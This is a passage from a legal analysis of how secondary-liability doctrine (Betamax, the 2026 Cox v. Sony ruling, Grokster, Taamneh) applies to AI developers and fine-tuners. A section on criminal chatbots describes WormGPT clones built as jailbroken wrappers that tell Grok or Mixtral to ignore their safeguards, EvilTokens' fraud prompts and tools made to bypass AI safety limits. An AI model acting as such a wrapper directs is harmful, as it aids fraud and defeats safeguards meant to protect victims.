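Posner's version of the rule would require much more of an AI company than the Betamax wording does. The company would need evidence of what its customers do and a good reason for leaving out any affordable safeguard. A company that runs a model on its own servers could gather that evidence from its records, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with private copies.

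Posner recognised a good argument for considering possible uses as well as actual ones. When the Supreme Court decided the Betamax case, nobody knew how many people would want to buy or rent films on tape. Playing those films later became the main use of video recorders and made the film industry a great deal of money. A court that counted only the uses of the late 1970s would have left this one out.

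### Cox v. Sony

In the next major case, Sony was on the copyright owners' side. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, an agent for Sony and other record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices of alleged infringement, according to the National Law Review. Cox could match the internet address in each notice to an account, but not to a particular person in the household or business that held it.

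Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with warnings and ended with the loss of the account. Over the two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable and awarded the labels just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion in total.

An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages. It rejected vicarious liability, which depends on a financial interest in the infringement, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. But it upheld contributory liability because Cox knew that particular accounts were infringing, expected them to continue and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

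The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. According to the majority opinion, as quoted by Ochoa, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, or that the service is "tailored to infringement". Thomas defined such a service as one "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the two routes follow sections 271(b) and 271(c) of the patent statute.

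Cox was not liable on either ground. It had discouraged infringement, however weakly, by sending warnings and suspending and terminating accounts, and people use internet access for many things besides copying music.

Most of this was already in the earlier cases, but the word "only" is new. The majority rejected the standard that appeals courts had applied for more than 50 years, which held suppliers liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that the Court should not expand such liability beyond its own precedents. Ochoa finds this poorly supported. The majority cited Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in Grokster for the "tailored" route, but Ginsburg did not use that word, wrote for only three justices and never suggested that there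 were only two ways to prove contributory liability.

Cox has probably ended the half of Posner's test that required a service in a copyright case to prove that prevention would have cost too much. Thomas repeated the Court's earlier statement that failing to take steps against infringement cannot create contributory liability on its own, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The other half, which requires evidence of real lawful use, may have survived. Courts still have to decide when a use is "substantial" or "commercially significant", and a use that nobody has ever made of a mature product meets neither standard. Aimster would probably still lose, because its tutorial looks like inducement.

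#### The concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. She would have kept other judge-made kinds of secondary liability, particularly aiding and abetting, which requires an intention to help the wrongdoer succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intention from knowledge, if the supplier went ahead despite being substantially certain of the result.

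Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes Sotomayor's example of what the majority's rule allows. An internet provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a company that it knows runs a website containing only illegal copies. Sotomayor also thought the majority had made part of a 1998 statute pointless. Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright claims if, among other things, they had a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. A provider that faces no realistic risk of liability has no reason to earn that protection.

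Cox would have won under Sotomayor's approach because it knew too little about who was infringing. After three notices about a family home, it could expect more infringement over that connection, but it could not tell which family member was responsible or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about connections it sold to universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers often knows more, because it can read what an account holder asks for and what the model produces. It would therefore have a weaker defence that it knew too little.

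#### Products and services

Ochoa mainly objects that the majority, in applying its rule, ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold video recorders and had no further dealings with the buyers. It knew that some would infringe but couldn't find out which ones. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and received notices about particular accounts. Ochoa argues that the majority did not address the real question, which was whether a provider must stop serving a specific user once it learns that the user intends to infringe.

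The Betamax opinion supports this complaint. Stevens stressed that Sony's only contact with users was at the moment of sale, and contrasted this with earlier cases in which the supplier could control what the infringer did. In a footnote, he added that Sony did not supply "identified individuals known by it to be engaging in continuing infringement". Cox came much closer to doing that, although it could identify a household rather than an individual.

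Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, are almost as critical of the reasoning. They think the majority mischaracterised precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". But they approve of the decision on balance, because it clarified a confused area of law and gave courts a fairly workable standard. Ochoa also concedes that the rule is clear, though he would have preferred the concurrence.

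Ochoa's argument about precedent is stronger, and this matters for AI because companies supply models in both ways. Publishing a model's weights is like selling a Betamax, since the developer has no further contact with the user. Running a chatbot is like providing internet access, except that the company can see more of what its customers are doing. Under Cox, the staple-article rule protects the developer and the chatbot company equally, although only the chatbot company could stop a customer it knew was breaking the law.

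Cox did not change vicarious liability, and because it is a copyright decision, it does not bind courts hearing claims about fraud, hacking or violence. It may not even extend to trademarks. Since 1982 the Supreme Court has held that a supplier is liable for trademark infringement if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The Court rejected a similar standard in Cox, and Ochoa expects the lower courts to disagree about whether the trademark standard survives.

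### AI companies after Cox

AI companies began relying on the decision within months. The New York Times and other newspapers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming among other things that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In March 2025, a year before Cox, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss that claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). After Cox, OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling made without a trial and based on the parties' written claims and answers.

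*New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), from the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the Times dropped the claim instead of defending it. Concord Music had already dropped its secondary-liability claims against Anthropic, according to the blog. The Times tried to bring a different claim against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed specifically to train OpenAI's models. The allegation resembles an attempt to use the "tailored" route, since it describes a service with a single customer and a single purpose.

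In his August 2026 orders, Stein dismissed the newspapers' claims about infringement by users "with prejudice", so they cannot bring them again. He also dismissed with prejudice the active claim of Ziff Davis, another publisher in the litigation, but Ziff Davis may still bring claims about some newer models, including o3 and GPT-5. He denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the plaintiffs had already conceded what OpenAI wanted. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the orders. Stein also refused to let the newspapers add the new claim against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their case. Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, notes that the request came late in the litigation.

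OpenAI therefore escaped the claims without a ruling that ChatGPT has substantial lawful uses or that Cox protects chatbots. The plaintiffs' retreat suggests experienced copyright lawyers thought they would lose, but it sets no precedent. Stein also did not decide whether a platform built for one AI company could count as tailored to infringement.

Midjourney, which runs an image generator, has met more resistance. In July 2026 it sought judgment against Disney and Warner Bros. on their contributory claims. It argued that a service provider is not liable merely because some users use the service to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that Cox does not rule out claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's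 *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney answered on 25 August that the studios had alleged no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement. Because the studios' reply relies on inducement, they could win even if Midjourney proved that most of its customers make lawful pictures.

On 31 March 2026, six days after Cox, a federal court in California allowed a contributory claim against Twitter (now X) to continue. Michael Grecco Productions, a photography business, had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about copies of its photographs and alleged that Twitter did nothing. The law firm FKKS (2026) explains that the court distinguished Cox in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations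 were true, so Twitter could still win.

FKKS concludes, provisionally, that Cox does not protect a company that is wilfully blind to specific infringement. That may be a sensible rule, but it is difficult to get from the majority's opinion. Ignoring a notice is a failure to act, and the majority held that knowledge combined with a failure to act is not enough. Ochoa reads Cox the same way: taken literally, even knowledge of specific infringing files does not amount to inducement unless the company also takes some active step to promote infringement. If higher courts accept the distinction in Grecco, an AI company will have a reason to respond to complaints about particular users or outputs, even if its model has many lawful uses. If they reject it, that reason will have to come from another part of the law. (FKKS also describes Nazemian v. NVIDIA, in which a claim survived because it concerned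 one part of a larger toolkit. "What is being judged" covers that case.)

### A narrow model that passes

Suppose the security firm from the clinic example sells a model it fine-tuned only to find software flaws. Banks, hospitals and volunteer programmers widely use it to find and fix flaws in their own code. Criminals use it to look for ways into other people's networks. The staple-article rule comes from patent and copyright law, so a court hearing the clinic's case would be applying it by analogy.

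The model passes every version of the test in Betamax. Many people use it for a legitimate purpose, it is capable of that use, and the use is commercially significant because companies pay for it. The model also isn't tailored to wrongdoing in the sense used in Cox. The firm could lose this protection by advertising the model to criminals, but that would be inducement, which depends on the firm's conduct.

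Posner's test would be harder for the firm to meet. The firm would need evidence that defenders actually use the model, such as customer records or reports of repaired flaws. If criminal use was also substantial, the firm would have to explain why it had not done more to prevent that use. A firm that ran the model on its own servers could check who its customers were, and would struggle to argue that such a simple check was disproportionately costly. If it had published the weights, it could do very little after release, and the argument would be about whether it should have published them.

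Aimster had the opposite result. Its software could send any kind of file, but it failed the test because nobody could show that people used it for anything except infringement. The security model passes even though it has a single purpose. So a seller's protection does not depend on how many things its product can do. A general-purpose model will usually pass because people do so many lawful things with it, but the staple-article rule gives courts no reason to treat its developer more leniently than the security firm. The rule supports strict treatment only for models with few lawful uses, such as the fine-tune that is useful only for faking nude pictures of real people.

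The rule also doesn't depend on how bad the misuse is. If 990 of the security firm's 1,000 customers are defenders and ten are criminals, the proportion of lawful use is 99% whether the criminals steal a mailing list or shut down a hospital's intensive care unit. The studios' failure to prove that time-shifting harmed them did help Sony in the Betamax case, but only because harm is relevant to fair use. Posner held that copyright owners do not have to show financial loss, and that if a service does nothing except enable infringement, the size of the loss is irrelevant to liability.

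This causes few problems in copyright, where the usual injury is lost money and each extra unlawful copy of a song does about as much damage as the last. The harm from AI misuse varies far more. A model that millions of people use for cover letters and tax forms would pass the lawful-use test just as easily if it could also help one of them start an epidemic.

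## Intent: Grokster, aiding and abetting, and the evidence a fine-tune leaves

The staple-article rule doesn't protect a seller whose words or actions reveal unlawful intent. Premise 3 of the proposal is that a narrow fine-tune's purpose makes its supplier more blameworthy when somebody misuses it. This is true only if a model's narrowness is some evidence of what its maker wanted users to do.

### Kalem and Grokster

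In the 1911 case about the *Ben Hur* film, Kalem had made its product for an infringing use. It paid a man to read the novel and write out scenes, which actors performed for the camera. It advertised the film under the novel's title as "the Most Superb Moving Picture Spectacle Ever Produced in America". Kalem argued in its defence that it had only sold the film to dealers.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that it can be hard to say when a seller of ordinary goods becomes an accomplice. A Massachusetts court had held, for example, that a liquor seller does not share responsibility for a buyer's illegal plans merely by knowing of them and not caring. Holmes saw no such difficulty in Kalem's case. Kalem had made the film especially for showing the story on screen, its most conspicuous use, and had "invoked by advertisement" that use. The Court was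 willing to assume that cinemas could lawfully have shown the frames as still photographs, but this marginal use did not help Kalem.

The film's design and its advertising both pointed to infringement, so Holmes did not have to decide whether the design alone would have been enough. That question matters when someone makes a fine-tune and uploads it without promoting it.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software with a much wider range of uses. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs for swapping files directly between users' computers. The companies ran no central server, so they couldn't see which files people were copying. A statistician working for the film studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. But people could also share Shakespeare's plays, or songs that musicians wanted to give away. An appeals court decided that these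 lawful uses protected both companies, because neither knew of specific infringements at a time when it could have acted.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. Under its inducement rule, a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. The copyright owner must prove this purpose through clear statements or other active steps, and once it does, the device's lawful uses are no defence. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, and neither is giving them ordinary technical support and updates.

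The U.S. Supreme Court emphasised three kinds of evidence against the companies. The most striking was their pursuit of Napster's users. Napster was an earlier file-sharing service that the courts were then close to shutting down. The Court quoted a StreamCast executive who wrote of preparing to "capture the flood" of Napster's 32 million users. One draft advertisement asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" Nobody showed that StreamCast had published it, but the Court treated it as evidence of the company's purpose. StreamCast's chief technology officer said that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity. Grokster left less evidence, but it had put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find Grokster.

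The Court also noted that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had turned down an offer of help with monitoring and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. But the Court added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement is not enough to make a distributor liable if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

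The remaining evidence was how the companies made money. Both sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so heavier use brought in more money, and most heavy use was infringing. The Court said that this evidence alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent. That seems right, since almost any ad-funded business earns more from heavier use.

The missing filters and the advertising income could therefore strengthen a case against the companies but not establish one on their own. The case rested mostly on the companies' efforts to attract Napster's users. When the case went back, the trial court ruled that StreamCast had induced infringement, according to Seltzer's *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*. Cox left inducement as one of two routes to contributory liability in copyright.

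### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, the nearest equivalent is aiding and abetting. The claimant must show that the supplier helped the wrongdoer and meant to help, but doesn't have to show that the supplier suggested the wrongdoing.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack by the Islamic State (ISIS) on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. According to *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies* (Parr, 2024), the plaintiffs sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms, had earned advertising money from its posts, had recommended those posts to users and had removed too few of them.

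Congress had told courts to follow a 1983 case about a burglar named Bernard Welch, who killed a man during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and did not know about the killing. But she had kept the books for Welch's trade in stolen goods, deposited the buyers' cheques and falsified tax records. The court held her liable because she was generally aware of her part in a criminal enterprise and had given it substantial help.

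The Supreme Court dismissed the claim against the social-media companies. Parr explains that the Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale. A court can more readily infer that a supplier consciously took part when its help was direct and extraordinary, but the plaintiff needs stronger evidence when the help was slight or remote. The plaintiffs' case was weak on both knowledge and assistance. They did not allege that the attacker had used the platforms. Google had shared some advertising revenue with ISIS, but the plaintiffs did not say how much.

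The recommendation algorithms did not change the result. The Court called them "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched any kind of content with users likely to view it (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog, *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?*). Generality therefore has some value as a defence, since a system that treats all subjects alike does not favour wrongdoing. But a firm that sells a narrow security model to every customer on the same terms is also neutral, because it treats defenders and criminals alike.

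The plaintiffs might have won if the companies had given ISIS special treatment or encouragement. A separate legal duty to remove its posts would not have been enough, because the Court thought the companies' inaction too distant from the attack to count as knowing and substantial assistance. Parr describes two later cases in which judges let claims continue. In one, American officials had told Standard Chartered, a bank, that material from a Pakistani fertiliser company was in 80% of the homemade bombs used against American troops in Afghanistan. The plaintiffs alleged that the bank then gave the company a specially structured loan to increase production of that material. In the other, the telecommunications group MTN had allegedly entered a secret joint venture with a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard and supplied it with services that the public could not buy. Both defendants had allegedly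 tailored their help to a customer whose crimes they had reason to know about. A business that fine-tunes a model to a criminal group's order would be in a similar position, unlike one that sells the same model to everyone.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar principles to the sale of goods in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers for crimes others commit with their guns, but it makes an exception for a maker that knowingly breaks a gun law. Mexico argued that the makers had done this by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales. All nine justices rejected the claim.

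Mexico's main allegation was that the gun makers knew which dealers were supplying traffickers and kept supplying those dealers for profit. The Court doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the terms offered to everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting. It also found the allegation implausible, because the makers sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers. Mexico also complained that the makers had not restricted bulk sales or sales from dealers' homes. The Court treated this as a failure to act, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the supplier has a separate duty to act.

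Mexico's remaining allegations are the most relevant to fine-tunes because they concerned design and marketing. The makers had increased production of military-style rifles, used serial numbers that criminals could deface, and sold pistols with names such as "El Jefe" and one with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Mexico said these choices were meant to attract cartels. The Court answered that many ordinary Americans buy the rifles, and that the pistols may appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A design's particular appeal to criminals is therefore weak evidence of intent if many other people like it too.

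The Court gave *Direct Sales* (1943) as an example of what would have been enough. In that case, a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was more than 300 times as much of the drug in most months. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

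If a court applies this reasoning to Florida's claim that OpenAI aided and abetted mass shooters, the state will have one advantage over the plaintiffs in Taamneh, because the alleged questions to ChatGPT about the student union would connect the service with the attack far more closely than anything those plaintiffs alleged. But Florida would still have to show that OpenAI did more than serve the gunman as it served everyone else, or that it had a duty to intervene and that its failure to do so amounted to knowing and substantial help. The statute in the Mexican case covers only guns, so a victim of AI misuse who cannot prove aiding and abetting may still have a negligence claim.

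### Reading a fine-tune for intent

A lawyer could look for several kinds of evidence to prove what a modifier intended. The weights in the last column are estimates based on analogy with the cases above.

| Evidence | When it suggests wrongful intent | Innocent explanation | Weight on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data is useful only for committing a wrong | Defenders and researchers study the same attacks | Usually low |
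| Target benchmark (the standard test on which the maker tries to score well) | The test rewards success against real victims | A safety team needs to measure the same ability | Low |
| Name | It refers to a crime or to an earlier criminal service | The maker was joking or wanted attention | Low |
| Model card (a document describing a model's purpose, training and limits) | It explains how to use the model for a wrong | Researchers describe dangers so that others can prepare | High if it gives such instructions, otherwise low |
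| Advertising | It offers help with crime or appears where criminals trade | Words like "uncensored" also attract novelists and security testers | High if it offers such help, otherwise moderate |
| Price | The maker takes a share of the criminal's proceeds | Specialist work is expensive, and researchers often publish for nothing | Low, unless the price depends on the crime |
| Customers | The maker seeks out criminals or gives them special terms | Any product on open sale attracts some criminals | High if the maker courted them, otherwise low |

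Evidence of criminal purpose is strong if makers with that purpose often leave it and innocent makers rarely do. As an invented example, suppose 90% of people who build hacking models for criminals train them on working exploits, and 80% of people who build them for defenders do the same. Finding exploits in the training data would barely change the odds that a maker was working for criminals. But if half of the first group and only 1% of the second advertise on a crime forum, finding such an advertisement would multiply those odds by 50.

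OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss show that training data and benchmarks may reveal little about intent, because a criminal with the researchers' skills and budget could have chosen the same ones. Training data is much stronger evidence of intent when an honest maker would have no use for it. If someone trains an image adapter on a private woman's holiday photographs mixed with pornography, it is hard to think of an innocent reason unless she agreed to it.

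Removing a model's refusals is harder to interpret. Grokster and StreamCast had only failed to add a safeguard, whereas a modifier who trains out refusals actively removes one. That is more like StreamCast's decision to block the organisations monitoring its network. But refusals also hinder people doing lawful work, such as crime novelists and penetration testers, and the modifier may have intended the model for them. A court would need to know whom the modifier was trying to reach.

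The Supreme Court gave product names different weight in the two cases. Grokster's name counted against the company because it was apparently derived from Napster's, and other evidence showed that the company wanted Napster's customers. The name "El Jefe" did not count against Colt because it could also attract lawful buyers. A model called "HackerGPT" could likewise appeal to both attackers and defenders, so its name would be weak evidence of intent without evidence of where its maker had promoted it.

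A maker's replies to individual users can be stronger evidence of intent than any of its published material. Grokster and StreamCast received emails from people who wanted help playing copyrighted films they had downloaded, and the companies gave it. Grokster's founder said he often did not read such emails fully, but the Court still treated the companies' helpful replies as part of their message to users. Modifiers often answer questions on the pages where they publish their models. If a modifier explains to a user how to get a model to write a convincing message posing as a victim's bank, that reply would be better evidence of intent than the model's training data.

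### General models sold to criminals

Criminal chatbots show that a seller can have an obvious unlawful purpose without making a narrow model. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025), a hacker known as "Last" built the original WormGPT, which closed in 2023 after public exposure, on the open-weight model GPT-J. Other sellers then took over the name. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks found two new versions on BreachForums, a dark-web forum, one running on Mistral AI's Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok.

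The seller of the Grok version may not have trained anything. The researchers concluded that this version was probably a "wrapper", according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Its standing instructions had the chatbot play a character and ignore Grok's safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the two versions wrote phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and code for stealing login details when one of the researchers tested them.

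One version was labeled an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise described in harmless terms. The seller used the name of WormGPT, a notorious criminal service, and advertised on a criminal forum, so it is hard to believe the tool was meant for harmless uses, such as helping novelists, that the description alone might suggest. Goldman, in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, doubted that courts would often see another company pursue a closed service's former customers as Grokster had. The reuse of WormGPT's name appears to be such a case, aimed at fraudsters rather than music fans.

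EvilTokens, a chatbot for email fraud, left even plainer evidence. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that it went on sale through Telegram in February 2026, for $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Once a customer had broken into an email account, the chatbot could search it for planned payments, work out who controlled the organisation's money and draft messages in the name of someone the victim trusted. Its ready-made prompts included one for finding the organisation's "money movers". Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations.

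EvilTokens drew on several AI models, apparently including one of OpenAI's. It used them for some of the most ordinary tasks people give a general-purpose model, such as summarising emails, translating them and drafting replies, so an engineer who tested those skills would find nothing narrow about them. But the prompts told customers how to commit fraud, and in Grokster the Court named teaching users how to infringe as a standard form of inducement.

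Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that works on security in health care, obtained court authorisation in the United States to take the service offline. In September 2026 London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. The police have released both on bail while they investigate. ("Laws against tools made for wrongdoing" covers offences that punish the making of a tool.)

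Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier case, a lawsuit the company filed in Virginia in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says members altered the capabilities of AI services, including its own, and resold access with detailed instructions for making illicit images, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, adds that the defendants designed tools specifically to bypass the services' safeguards. If Microsoft is right about the instructions, they would be good evidence of inducement, whatever else the altered services could do.

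Nothing in these reports suggests that xAI, Mistral or OpenAI, which made the underlying models, encouraged the sellers, and OpenAI helped Microsoft disrupt EvilTokens. A model used for fraud can therefore have one supplier who intended the fraud and another who did not. A rule that excused every supplier because the model is general-purpose would also excuse the sellers who intended the fraud.

### A dangerous model published for research

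Suppose a university laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model to find and exploit flaws in hospital equipment. It publishes the weights so that hospitals and other researchers can use the model for red-teaming, attacking a system to find its weak points before a criminal does. The model card explains this purpose. A criminal downloads the model and uses it to shut down a clinic's scanners.

This model is much narrower than anything the operators of EvilTokens sold, and its training data could be mistaken for a criminal's. But the laboratory has not encouraged anybody to attack a clinic. It knew that some downloaders might, and in Grokster the Court held that such knowledge was not enough for liability. The laboratory gave the criminal the same files as everyone else and no special help, so the aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail for the same reasons as Mexico's.

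A statement on the model card that the model is for research would not prove the laboratory's intent, because a criminal could write the same thing. Grokster warned users about infringing files when copyright owners threatened it, but it never blocked anyone. A court would compare what the laboratory said with what it did. Plans for experiments, published results and early warnings to the equipment's manufacturers would support its claim to be doing research, while evidence that a staff member helped a stranger attack a named hospital would undermine it.

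Publishing the weights to everyone is the hardest decision for the laboratory to explain. It could have given copies to hospitals and researchers who asked, so the wish to help them does not fully explain an open release. There are still honest reasons for one, since independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and others can check a result more easily if they can download the model. Like the missing filters in Grokster, an open release could make other evidence of bad intent more convincing but could not replace it. The laboratory may well have been careless, but that is a separate accusation, discussed in "Reasonable care".

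### Does narrowness show intent?

Whether a model's narrowness is evidence of its maker's intent depends on what "narrow" means. If a model just has few abilities, that is almost no evidence of its maker's attitude to crime. A maker who built it for one purpose, such as finding software flaws, did want it to have that capability, but it takes separate evidence to show that they also wanted criminals to exploit the flaws.

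A model with hardly any lawful uses is different, because a court may presume intent from the sale of an article that is "good for nothing else", an old patent-law phrase that the Court repeated in Grokster. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer gave descramblers as an example of a product that the Betamax rule would not protect, even if somebody could think of a lawful use for one. A fine-tune useful only for faking nude pictures of real people would probably fall into this category, and its narrowness would be evidence of intent because the supplier has no plausible innocent reason for supplying it.

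Narrowness can also matter indirectly, through the sliding scale in Taamneh. Suppose a man asks a modifier for an adapter that produces sexual images of a particular former girlfriend, and the modifier makes it. The base model could not depict her, so the modifier has supplied the missing capability to a known person with an obvious plan. Such direct help makes it much easier to infer that the modifier consciously took part. The developer of the base image model gave far more remote help and would be liable only if it had shown its intent in some other way.

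In most other cases, narrowness is merely correlated with intent. People who want to help criminals often build specialised tools, but so do people who want to stop them, and the sellers of WormGPT and EvilTokens used general-purpose models. Premise 3 is therefore true of some narrow fine-tunes, but usually because of how their makers promoted them or whom they chose to help. A supplier of a general-purpose model who did the same things would be just as blameworthy.

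## What is being judged: the whole product, a part or a capability

A court must decide what the product is before it can ask whether the product has lawful uses or what its maker wanted people to do with it. In the clinic example, the security firm uploaded only an adapter, made to help a model break into networks. But users run the adapter with the base model, and the two together can still summarise contracts and answer medical questions. If the court treats this working system as the product, the firm supplied something general, even though the adapter alone is specific. Premise 1 of the proposal, that courts can tell general from specific, therefore depends on courts first choosing what to examine.

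### NVIDIA's toolkit and its scripts

A federal court in California faced this choice in May 2026. Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, had sued the chipmaker NVIDIA for training its own language models on pirated copies of their books. They also made a contributory claim about the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit NVIDIA gave its customers for building and training language models. They alleged that it included scripts (small automated programs) that downloaded a text collection called The Pile and prepared it for training. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* reports their allegation that one part of The Pile contained about 196,640 books.

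Nine days after the Supreme Court decided Cox, NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that the decision defeated this claim. It called the toolkit a "general-purpose AI development platform" and listed lawful uses such as speech recognition, biomolecular analysis and training on licensed text. NVIDIA said the download was an optional setting that worked only if a customer modified the script, and that the same tool could prepare any dataset. It added that the plaintiffs had not named a customer who used the tool to download The Pile. NVIDIA warned that the plaintiffs' theory could make the suppliers of cloud platforms and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run) liable for whatever their customers did.

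On 5 May, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports. He examined the scripts instead of the toolkit. His reason was that the authors alleged the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*. He contrasted the scripts with the recorder in Betamax and the internet service in Cox.

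Tigar also allowed the authors to argue inducement. NVIDIA had said that inducement requires promoting the unlawful use, but Loeb & Loeb explain that Tigar treated advertising as only one example of inducement. Writing and distributing code that fetches copyrighted files could be another. On this reasoning, supplying a part whose only purpose is unlawful may satisfy both routes to liability that Cox left open. Tigar dismissed the vicarious liability claim because the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but not that it could stop customers from obtaining pirated books. He gave them permission to amend the claim.

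This was a ruling on the pleadings, so Tigar had to assume the authors' allegations were true. If customers did use the scripts on their own data, the scripts had another purpose. The *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the two sides until 12 February 2027 to finish gathering facts.

The scripts might also be divided into smaller parts. The Pile contained other text besides the books, and NVIDIA says it trained one of its own models only on that other text. A customer might have wanted that text too. The authors could answer that a careful supplier would have written a script that left the books out, but then they would be dividing the script just as they divided the toolkit.

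### When patent courts judge a part alone

Cox defines a tailored service by its uses but gives no rule for deciding where a service begins and ends. Section 271(c) of the patent statute may be a source for one, since NVIDIA's own brief traces the "tailored" route to it. Between 2008 and 2010, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided four disputes under that section over whether to judge a whole product or a part of it. Its decisions don't bind a judge in a copyright or injury case, but they are the most developed law on the problem and mostly favour the authors' approach.

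The Federal Circuit's *Ricoh Company, Ltd. v. Quanta Computer Inc* (2008) concerned drives that could read and write discs. Ricoh had patented methods of writing to discs, including one that paused a recording when the drive ran short of data. The trial court dismissed Ricoh's contributory infringement claim against Quanta, which made the drives, because customers could also use them lawfully to read discs.

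The appeals court disagreed by two judges to one. Nobody seemed to dispute that Quanta would be liable if it sold a bare chip that only carried out Ricoh's methods and customers used it. The majority held that Quanta could not escape liability "merely by embedding that microcontroller in a larger product" with an additional, separable feature. It borrowed an example from Ricoh, in which somebody has patented a way of taking messages on an answering machine. If only the whole product counted, a company selling an infringing machine could end its liability by building a telephone into it.

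The majority worried that sellers could evade the statute by adding a little extra hardware. A company that made the infringing part and assembled the final product itself would never be liable, and the patent owner could often sue only the customers. The majority also thought that a part useful only for infringement is equally strong evidence of intent whether the seller ships it alone or inside something else.

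Judge Arthur Gajarsa dissented. The statute covers a person who "sells" a component, and in his view Quanta sold drives rather than components. He thought the majority's rule would also apply to Dell, HP and every other company that resold the drives. He also said the evidence had not shown that the drives contained a wholly separable infringing part. The majority left that question to the trial court, so it did not hold Quanta liable.

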